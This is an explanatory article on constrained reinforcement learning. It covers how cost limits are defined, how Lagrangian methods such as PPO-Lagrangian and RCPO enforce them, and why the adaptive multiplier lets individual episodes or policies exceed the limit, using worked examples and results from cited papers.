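# Enforcing cost limits in constrained reinforcement learning, episode by episode

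## What does a cost limit in reinforcement learning require?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on its total. The cost counts something undesirable, such as steps spent in a dangerous area or above a speed limit. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the total cost under its limit.

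An engineer can specify a cost limit before training. The alternative is to use a single number, the reward, and subtract a penalty whenever the agent does something bad. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued against this because nobody can calculate before training which size of penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The usual methods for enforcing a limit aim only to keep the average cost across runs below it, so a particular run can still exceed the limit.

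### A robot on a floor with hazards

In an example task, a small robot must reach a marked spot on a floor. Circles on the floor mark hazards, but the robot can drive through them, and sometimes that is the shortest way.

The *state* consists of the robot's sensor readings at one moment, which give its speed, the direction of the goal and the nearness of hazards. An *action* is a pair of commands, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting position to the time limit. At every step the robot earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal and a larger one for arriving, and it incurs a cost of 1 if it is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. R is the total reward over an episode, C is the total cost, and d is the limit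 on C.

The same policy produces different values of C on different runs because the goal and hazards are in new places each time and the policy samples its actions from the probabilities it assigns. Each policy therefore has a distribution of episode costs, and a limit has to refer to some feature of that distribution.

The algorithm learns by updating its policy repeatedly. For each update, it runs the current policy for a while and records each state, action, reward and cost. This record is called a *rollout*. The algorithm uses it to train *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward, or how much cost, is still to come from a given state. If an action led to more reward than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar states, and if it led to less, less probable. It then discards the rollout and collects a new one with the changed policy. For their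 simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per update, or thirty episodes of 1,000 steps, and trained for ten million steps. That comes to about 330 successive policies and 10,000 episodes.

In the experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), as in most such work, the critics learn *discounted* totals, in which later costs count for less, while the limit applies to the plain sum. Even a perfect cost critic of this kind therefore estimates a slightly different quantity from the one the limit applies to.

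### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a system of states, actions and rewards in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated the case of one controller with several objectives, such as delay and throughput, who optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. With one reward and one cost, the problem reads:

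$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode that the policy produces, and 𝔼 is the average over all such episodes, each weighted by its probability. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. This form is appealing partly because the expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the expected reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that a weighted sum of the two is therefore just another reward, so ordinary algorithms can work on it.

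The constraint applies only to the mean of C. Since costs are never negative, a mean of at most d implies that at most half of the episodes can cost 2d or more, and at most a quarter can cost 4d or more (Markov's inequality). The CMDP still permits as many as a quarter of all episodes to cost four times the limit.

### Two routes and a limit of 4

A simpler version of the floor has a single fork. Route A earns a reward of 8 and costs 5, route B earns 3 and costs 3, and the limit is 4. These numbers are adapted from an example in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024). That example has three routes and forces the policy to take each at least a tenth of the time, so its results differ from the ones here.

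Let p be the probability that the policy takes A. Then:

$$\text{average cost}=5p+3(1-p)=3+2p$$

$$\text{average reward}=8p+3(1-p)=3+5p$$

Choosing A more often always increases the average reward, so the best policy makes p as large as the cost constraint allows. The condition 3 + 2p ≤ 4 gives p = ½. This policy chooses each branch of the fork half the time, earns 5.5 on average and costs exactly 4 on average, so it is the correct solution of the CMDP. But half of its episodes cost 3 and the other half cost 5, which is over the limit.

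If instead every episode must have a cost of at most 4, the policy can never take A, so it always takes B and earns 3. This stricter reading lowers the reward from 5.5 to 3, a drop of a bit under half.

The coin toss in this example reflects a general result. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) studies optimisation with discounted totals and M constraints, and proves that, if any policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal one that needs at most M actions more than a policy that never randomises. With one limit, that means at most one extra action, which here is A at the fork. An optimal policy for a CMDP can thus mix a behaviour that complies with one that does not, in whatever proportion brings the mean down to d.

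### Other things the limit can mean

Some requirements fall between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of every episode, and the two routes are enough to compare them. The third row of the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a given fraction of the worst episodes, here the worst tenth of all episodes.

| The cost stays under the limit... | Condition | Largest share of episodes on route A | Average reward |
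|---|---|---|---|
| on average | mean of C ≤ 4 | 50% | 5.5 |
| with probability at least 90% | P(C ≤ 4) ≥ 0.9 | 10% | 3.5 |
| in the worst tenth of episodes, on average | CVaR of C at 10% ≤ 4 | 5% | 3.25 |
| in every episode | P(C ≤ 4) = 1 | 0% | 3 |

The third row allows A in at most 5% of episodes. At that rate, the worst tenth of episodes is half A and half B, with an average cost of 4, and taking A more often would push that average over the limit. Not every paper defines CVaR this way. Jiang and colleagues use the name for a constraint on the expected *excess* over the limit, which is a related but different quantity.

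Only the first row is the standard CMDP. Whether it is good enough depends on what the cost represents. If the cost is energy and an operator pays the electricity bill for a fleet of robots, a limit on the average is acceptable, since expensive and cheap runs offset each other on the bill. Mechanical wear is similar. But if each robot runs on a battery and can get stranded partway, the limit has to hold on every run, because using less energy on one run doesn't help a robot stranded on another. The limit also has to hold on every run when the cost is harm that can't be undone, such as injuring a person, where much more is at stake.

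For that last kind of harm, the bottom row would be ideal, but it may be unachievable in a noisy world because every policy that does the task carries some small chance of an accident. The natural fallback is to require safety with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to remain in a set of safe states for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. An expected-cost constraint can also guarantee this if the limit is tiny, because the probability that the robot enters a hazard at all is never larger than the expected number of steps it spends in one. For example, if the mean is at most 0.05 hazard steps per episode, the robot enters a hazard in at most 5% of episodes.

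Testing the mean is more cautious than limiting the probability directly, though. If a robot enters a hazard in only 1% of episodes but stays there for a hundred steps each time, its mean cost is 1, which is twenty times too high for that test. With a limit of 25 steps, the inequality gives no information, because a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway.

A limit can also apply to every *step*. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts average vehicle speed, which depends on totals, with collision avoidance, which has to hold at each moment. In its small control problem, a quantity should stay at or below zero. The best controller under a constraint on the sum meets that constraint comfortably, but the quantity goes above zero at the third time step because negative values at other steps offset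 it. Such offsetting cannot happen within an episode when costs are nonnegative, as they are in the CMDP above, but a policy can still reach the episode's whole cost limit in a short run of steps.

A per-step limit can allow an episode whose total cost exceeds the episode limit, so it is not simply the strictest kind of limit. In the example of Jiang and colleagues, route A incurs a cost of 3 at the first place and 2 at the second. A cap of 3 on each step always allows route A, although its total of 5 exceeds the episode limit of 4. To enforce the episode limit, the cap has to shrink as the cost accumulates. Wachi and colleagues prove that an episode's total cost stays within d if and only if the cost at every step is no more than what remains of the budget. On route A, the budget falls from 4 to 1 after the first place, which is not enough to cover the 2 at the second.

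Wachi and colleagues also remark that requirements which must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward. The last column of the table shows this loss of reward. Most of it comes from reducing the share of episodes on route A from 50% to 10%, and going from 10% to zero loses only another 0.5. This pattern is specific to these numbers, and on another problem most of the loss could come from eliminating the last few per cent.

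### The final policy, or every policy along the way

Each of these conditions applies to a single policy, but training produces hundreds, so someone has to decide which of those policies must comply. The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best. Ray and colleagues note that it does not, by itself, describe how to satisfy the constraint during exploration.

If all training takes place in a simulator, it is reasonable to judge the final policy alone. On a physical robot, however, 10,000 training episodes are 10,000 real trips across the floor, many of them made before the policy has learned to avoid hazards. Ray and colleagues therefore proposed also reporting the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the corresponding target is 0.025. A run of ten million steps that just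 meets this target still spends 250,000 steps in hazards.

Ray and colleagues concede that a training run that swings far above and far below the limit can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Stricter measures of violations during learning don't let the swings below the limit offset those above it. Wachi and colleagues sort existing methods by when their safety is supposed to hold. They find that methods that aim at safety only after convergence usually limit the episode total, while those that try to guarantee it during training as well usually limit each step. This is roughly what one would expect, since a program can check a single action before the robot carries it out, but the total isn't known until the episode ends.

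### Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on how well methods keep costs within a limit comes from one family of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released the first version, Safety Gym, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it. The robot on the floor with hazards is one of its navigation tasks. Each task's name combines the robot, the task and the difficulty level. In PointGoal1, the simple Point robot drives to a series of goals at level 1, which has some hazards; level 2 has many more. In the Button tasks the robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects, and in the Push tasks it moves a box. The simulator draws a new layout for every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one floor.

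The other group consists of locomotion tasks. A simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant", earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists thresholds of 0.74 for the hopper and 2.62 for the ant.

Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. In the Goal tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, and according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, an episode ends only when it reaches the time limit. Stopping a run when the task could continue is called *truncation*.

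The customary limit, d = 25, comes from the experiments of Ray and colleagues, who deliberately left the choice of limit to the user of their software. If each bad step has a cost of 1, this limit allows 25 bad steps in 1,000. It is much harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Ji and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a widely used algorithm, without taking cost into account. On PointGoal1, the cost was 1.93 times the limit, or about 48 per episode, so a policy would have to spend roughly half as much time in hazards to comply. On the ant task, the cost was 38 times the limit, or about 958, because the ant was speeding in nearly every step.

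Papers also change the settings. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* lengthens the simulator's time step in the navigation tasks to 2.5 times the original, so its costs are not directly comparable with those of Ji and colleagues on tasks of the same name. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit d to 0 instead of 25. Nonnegative costs can average zero only if practically every episode costs zero, so the average constraint and the per-episode constraint are the same at d = 0, but not at any higher limit.

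## How do Lagrangian methods fold cost into the reward?

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises one number and has no way to enforce a separate limit on cost. Lagrangian methods therefore subtract λ units of reward for every unit of cost. The training program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

### The price and the folded reward

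Let J_R be a policy's expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost, the two averages in the CMDP. The *Lagrangian* combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the cost limit d is 25, the method subtracts 10λ from the reward of a policy with an average cost of 35 and adds 10λ to the reward of a policy with an average cost of 15.

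To see how this formula contains the original problem, take one policy and look for the λ that makes 𝓛 as small as possible. If the policy's average cost is above d, a larger λ always makes 𝓛 smaller, without end. If the average cost is at or below d, the smallest value is J_R, which λ = 0 gives. So a policy over the limit scores minus infinity, and any other policy scores exactly its own reward. Choosing the policy with the best score is then the same as solving the CMDP:

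$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

Ray and colleagues state the problem in this form and try to solve it by changing the policy in small steps that increase 𝓛 while changing λ in small steps that decrease it.

For the policy's side, hold λ fixed and write the totals as sums over the steps t of an episode:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t (r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]+\lambda d$$

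The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The other terms combine into the expected total of a single signal, r − λc, called the *folded reward*. Any standard algorithm can maximise this total.

For λ's side, the slope of 𝓛 with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A step downhill therefore gives this rule:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big]_+$$

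η is the step size, and the bracket with a plus sign replaces a negative result with zero. Otherwise, a policy well under the limit could push λ below zero, and the agent would then earn reward for driving into hazards.

The Lagrange multiplier penalizes every unit of cost equally, whichever episode it falls in. Folding cost into the reward therefore ignores how cost is spread over episodes, just as the CMDP does, although some methods penalize only episodes that end over the limit.

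### One training loop of PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined this scheme with PPO to get PPO-Lagrangian, which is now a standard baseline. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes an implementation. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The program collects a rollout, or batch, with the current policy and notes the average total cost of its episodes, which serves as the estimate of J_C.
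2. It fits the reward critic and the cost critic to the batch. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic expected in that state is the action's *advantage*. Each action has a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C.
3. It combines the two advantages into one number, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
4. It makes actions with a positive combined advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one update.
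5. It moves λ by the rule above and starts again with a new batch.

Suppose that cutting across a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is (2 − 1.5)/1.5, or about 0.33, so the shortcut becomes more probable. At λ = 1, it is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, so the shortcut becomes less probable. If the policy's average cost is 48 and the limit is 25, one update with η = 0.01 raises λ by 0.01 × (48 − 25) = 0.23.

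OmniSafe's code updates λ before the policy, whereas its tutorial, *Lagrangian Methods*, puts that step last. The order only determines whether the new λ first applies to the current batch or the next one. The tutorial also omits the λd term from its Lagrangian. The omission doesn't affect the policy update, but the λ update depends on the limit d, which the tutorial's formula for that update includes.

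Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined advantage from growing with λ, without changing which actions have a positive one. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) studied the reverse problem, minimising cost while keeping reward above a floor. They note that a constraint is usually out of reach at the start of learning, so the multiplier can become very large before the policy complies, and that large swings in the training signal destabilise most algorithms of this type. After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost 0.9, so the policy learns little about its task until λ falls again.

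### Why λ has to move more slowly than the policy

The update rule adjusts the multiplier λ according to the difference between the measured cost and the limit, but the measured cost comes from a policy that learned mostly under earlier values of λ. If λ has just doubled and the policy has not yet adapted, the cost is still above the limit, and the rule raises λ again even if the new value was already sufficient. The resulting swings are a known weakness of the method, and PID updates, borrowed from control engineering, aim to damp them.

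The theory deals with this by separating two timescales. The policy learns quickly enough that λ looks constant to it, and λ moves slowly enough that each measured cost is close to the cost of the best policy for the current price. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual conditions on the step sizes η₁ for λ and η₂ for the policy at update k:

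$$\sum_k \eta_1(k)=\sum_k \eta_2(k)=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\big(\eta_1(k)^2+\eta_2(k)^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_1(k)}{\eta_2(k)}\to 0$$

Because the step sizes have infinite sums, both quantities can move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out, and the vanishing ratio makes one quantity update increasingly slowly relative to the other.

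Training runs only approximate these conditions. In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a step size of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.0000005 for λ, a ratio of 600. They also decayed λ's step size, multiplying it by one minus a billionth each time, but this reduces it by at most 0.1% over a million steps, so it was effectively constant.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler and colleagues built Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) on this idea. At every step, RCPO computes the folded reward r − λc and passes only this number to a single critic. The critic learns to estimate the discounted total of the folded reward, and the policy learns from the critic. The critic is updated fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest.

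The update of λ uses the original constraint, measured on complete episodes, rather than the critic's estimate. Tessler and colleagues wanted to allow limits on averages or on the probability of failure, and a critic cannot learn these by the usual method of building each state's estimate from the next state's. The discounted cost inside the folded reward therefore only guides the policy towards compliance, and λ keeps rising until the original constraint holds.

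"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the constraint. The proof assumes bounded rewards and the step-size conditions above. It also makes a more demanding assumption, that any policy whose discounted cost can't be reduced by a small change already satisfies the original constraint. The paper's example is a robot with a limit on average motor torque. Applying no torque satisfies the limit, so the assumption is reasonable if the robot can reach that behaviour by gradual changes from any starting policy. The assumption is harder to justify on a floor full of hazards, where a robot can settle into a mediocre route from which every small deviation increases the cost.

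Tessler and colleagues say that if the assumption fails, the algorithm still converges, but possibly to a policy that violates the constraint. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the policy satisfies the constraint on average over episodes, and only in the limit of infinite training. It also doesn't guarantee the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint.

### One critic or two

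RCPO's single critic has to relearn its values when λ changes, which PPO-Lagrangian avoids by using separate critics for reward and cost. For any fixed policy, the expected folded total from a state is V_R − λV_C, where V_R and V_C are the expected reward and cost still to come. If V_R is 10 and V_C is 4, the folded value is 8 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 2. With separate critics, the program gets the new value by changing one coefficient. A single critic trained at λ = 0.5 still gives 8 until it learns from further experience.

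In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) describe this relearning as slow after a large change in λ. They note that separate critics also involve extra work, because both networks have to learn how the policy moves through its surroundings. In their method, one network predicts which situations lie ahead, and two sets of weights convert that prediction into expected reward and expected cost. Bohez and colleagues reduce the work more simply, by using one network with separate outputs for expected reward and expected cost.

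If reward and cost have separate critics, changing λ does not by itself make either critic inaccurate. Both still need further training once the policy adapts to the new λ, because it then visits different states.

### The zero duality gap

The derivation above started from max-min, with the policy chosen first and λ second. The algorithms effectively work in the opposite order, since they pick a price, find a good policy for it and then adjust the price. The best folded result at a given price is the *dual function*:

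$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

D(λ) is never below P\*, the highest reward that a compliant policy can earn, because the maximisation in D(λ) includes the best compliant policy, whose cost term is positive or zero. The lowest value of D over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on P\*, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive, and then no value of λ leads to the true optimum. CMDPs seemed likely to have a positive gap because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy.

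*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit. The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy with those frequencies, and its expected reward and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit d, which makes the gap zero. Finding the best Lagrange multiplier is easy in principle, since D is a convex function with only as many variables as there are constraints.

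The theorem is about all conceivable policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can imitate any policy to within an error of ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the value Tessler and colleagues use, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in the literature do not meet the condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network has no direct way to represent a coin toss at a fork, where the policy turns hard left or hard right with equal probability.

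They also assume that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. On a small grid with a safe bridge and an unsafe one, the gap vanished when they used an exact solver, and shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per multiplier value.

The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the policy must handle the worst case. The duality gap in this problem is positive, and it disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

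### No fixed price picks the coin toss

Even when the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier λ may not lead to the optimal policy, as the two-route example shows. Route A has reward 8 and cost 5, route B has reward 3 and cost 3, and the cost limit is 4. Their folded values, 8 − 5λ and 3 − 3λ, are equal at λ = 2.5.

| Price λ | Folded value of A | Folded value of B | Best policy at this price | Average cost |
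|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −3 | always A | 5 |
| 2.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | any mixture | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | −7 | −6 | always B | 3 |

Adding back λd = 4λ gives the dual function. It equals 8 − λ when λ is below 2.5 and 3 + λ when λ is above 2.5, so its minimum is 5.5, at λ = 2.5. The best policy that meets the cost limit takes each route half the time and also has an expected reward of 5.5, so the duality gap is zero, consistent with the theorem.

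But at λ = 2.5 the policy that always takes A also has a Lagrangian of 8 − 2.5 × (5 − 4) = 5.5, as does every other mixture. Even with the right λ, an algorithm that maximises the folded reward could just as well return a policy that breaks the limit in every episode as the coin toss. At any other λ, the coin toss scores strictly lower than one of the pure routes. A fixed multiplier can therefore produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit or one that gives up reward needlessly, and it finds the optimum only by luck.

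*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two sites, must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and should otherwise be at the base. Tossing a coin at every move solves the task. With a fixed weight on each site, the agent either returns to the base as often as it can or stays at one site forever, unless both weights equal 1, in which case every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that policies that are optimal for the constrained task always maximize the weighted reward at the optimal weights, but other policies may maximize it too. Girstl and colleagues infer from the zero duality gap that Lagrangian training converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data, but the monitoring task is a counterexample.

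If λ keeps updating, the policy alternates between A and B. When λ falls below 2.5, the policy moves towards A, the cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises until the policy moves back towards B. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent always follows the best policy for the current λ while λ keeps updating, its long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and its average reward comes close to the optimum, within a small margin that shrinks as η does. This guarantee applies to the whole sequence of behaviour, so if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the last policy may be one that always takes A. To avoid this, they give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ after training ends.

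How much this matters depends on the task. In the two-route example, the best reward rises with the permitted cost along a straight line with a slope of 2.5, so every point on the line is equally good when λ = 2.5. Where the relation is curved, each λ selects the point where the slope equals λ, and a suitable fixed λ can bring the cost close to the limit. On a nearly straight stretch, however, a slight change in λ changes the cost a lot.

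### Hand-set and learned penalties

A hand-set penalty is a fixed λ, so it has the coin-toss problem, and someone also has to find the right value. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard that is when training video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only two of the 49 training runs produced a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 runs did.

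With a single cost, the search for a penalty weight is smaller, but the weight found for one task does not carry over to others. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with an average torque limit of 25%. Each table cell lists torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | RCPO, learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
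| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,013 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and so strong for the half-cheetah that the robot learned nothing useful. The learned multiplier brought all six robots near or below the limit, though three finished slightly over. It did badly on the walker, which complied without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward without one. Tessler and colleagues add that a fixed penalty suits only one phase of training. Rewards are small at first, so a penalty large enough for the end of training can outweigh them, and the agent may learn to avoid cost without ever learning the task.

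In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The best value varied greatly from task to task. They then compared the standard update rule with a PID version at several cost limits, and neither was consistently better.

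Learning λ also replaces one number to tune with two, the starting value and the step size. According to OmniSafe's tutorial, the results are sensitive to both, with low reward if they are too large and violations if they are too small. Still, a wrong step size does less harm than a wrong fixed penalty, because the update keeps adjusting λ to move the cost towards the limit. Across eighteen tasks in the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, the final PPO-Lagrangian policies had an average excess over the limit that was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, and they earned 24% of its reward. The excess measure counts average costs above the limit but doesn't subtract those below it, so a method whose average cost fluctuates around the limit would also show a small excess.

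## Why does an adaptive multiplier overshoot the limit?

The update rule changes λ only after a policy has incurred its cost, and each change is a small step proportional to the excess. λ is therefore a running total of past excess. It takes many updates above the limit to rise and many below it to fall, and meanwhile the policy can swing from one side of the limit to the other.

### A cycle on the two routes

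The two-route example has a cost limit of 4. The agent does better on route A (reward 8, cost 5) when λ is below 2.5 and on route B (reward 3, cost 3) when λ is above 2.5. Suppose the agent immediately finds the best policy for the current λ, the step size η is 0.2, and λ starts at 2.4.

| Update | λ | Folded value of A | Folded value of B | Route | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
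| 1 | 2.4 | −4.0 | −4.2 | A | +1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −5.0 | −4.8 | B | −1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −4.0 | −4.2 | A | +1 | 2.6 |

This goes on forever. The average cost is 4, exactly the limit, and the average reward is 5.5, the best that the CMDP allows. But every second policy takes A in all of its episodes and breaks the limit each time. A smaller step doesn't help. If λ starts at 2.49 and η = 0.02, λ alternates between 2.49 and 2.51, and the agent still takes A half the time.

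Real agents also need time to adapt to a new λ. Suppose the agent always follows the best route for the λ of five updates ago. λ then keeps rising after it passes 2.5, because the agent is still on A. The agent eventually alternates between eleven updates on A and eleven on B. λ swings between 1.4 and 3.6, and the average cost is still 4.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed this kind of swing in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, because the update rule raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit. λ therefore peaks just when the cost has come back down to the limit, and the large penalty pushes the cost further down than necessary. Control engineers call a rule that acts on accumulated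 error *integral control*, and this lag is typical of a badly tuned one. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

Dropping the memory does not solve the problem. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the λ that minimises the Lagrangian for a given policy jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as the cost crosses the limit. In the two-route example, an agent that set λ this way would again alternate between A and B, with much larger jumps in λ.

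### What the update does guarantee

The standard rule does keep the long-run average near the limit, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let J_k be the measured average cost of the k-th policy. The rule adds η(J_k − d) to λ and replaces a negative result with zero. That replacement can only make λ larger, so:

$$\lambda_{k+1}\ \ge\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_k-d)$$

Moving λ_k to the left and dividing by η gives an upper bound on the excess of one policy. In the sum of these bounds over K updates, every intermediate value of λ cancels:

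$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(J_k-d)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If λ stays below some fixed value, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the long-run average cost is at most d. The proof requires no assumption about how well the agent learns.

If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.2 in the two-route example, the agent takes A for thirteen updates, until λ reaches 2.6. The total excess is then 13, which equals the bound of 2.6/0.2. After 1,300 updates, the average excess is at most 0.01. With η = 0.02, the agent first takes A for about 125 updates, so a smaller step makes the initial violation last longer.

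In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) prove this bound for their method and extend it from measured to expected costs. The extension has to account for the order in which episodes finish, because several copies of the task run in parallel and a team that loses all its units early has its cost recorded early. They show that the total bias from this ordering is bounded, so its effect on the average approaches zero as the number of episodes grows.

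They also point out that the bound does not limit the number of violating episodes. With a limit of 25, a run could keep repeating a cycle of 24 policies that cost 26 and one that costs 1. The average cost would be exactly 25, but 96% of the policies would exceed the limit. In the bound, costs below the limit offset costs above it, whereas strong violation counts only the excess.

The condition that λ stays bounded can also fail. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem with a cost limit of zero. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent relies on a learned cost model that was trained without any examples of the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Raising the penalty therefore can't change the agent's choice. The folded reward of the unsafe action is 1 − λ × 0 = 1 at every λ, so the agent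 always chooses it. The real cost is 1 each time, so λ rises by η each time and grows without bound. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side stays at 1.

Yu and colleagues measured how often ordinary training exceeds the limit on two of the speed-limit tasks, with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies complied on average, with costs of 22.5 for the ant and 13.5 for a two-legged walker. In a rerun that logged all of training, the cost was above the limit in 38.7% of updates for the ant and 41.7% for the walker. It crossed the limit in only 5.2% and 9.0% of updates, respectively, so the violations came in long stretches. This pattern is closer to the slow agent's cycle than to the cycle that switches routes at every update.

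### Step sizes and damping

Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, derives when the swings arise in a stripped-down version of the loop. The policy is a single number θ. The reward is −aθ²/2, where a measures how sharply reward falls away from its peak, and the excess cost is cθ + b, where c measures how strongly θ affects cost. If η is the step size for λ and η_π the one for the policy, the loop oscillates exactly when:

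$$\frac{\eta}{\eta_\pi}>\frac{a^2}{4c^2}$$

A sufficiently slow λ therefore doesn't oscillate in this model, which fits the convergence theory's requirement that λ move more slowly than the policy. Common software does the reverse. Baelde found that in three widely used implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, including OmniSafe, the default step size for λ was 117 to 167 times the policy's. Tessler and colleagues had used a step size for λ that was 1/600 of the policy's. Baelde describes the software's ratios as upper bounds, and they do overstate the difference in speed, since PPO typically takes many policy steps for each step of λ. The large values also have a practical motive, because a slow λ lets the policy violate the limit for a long time.

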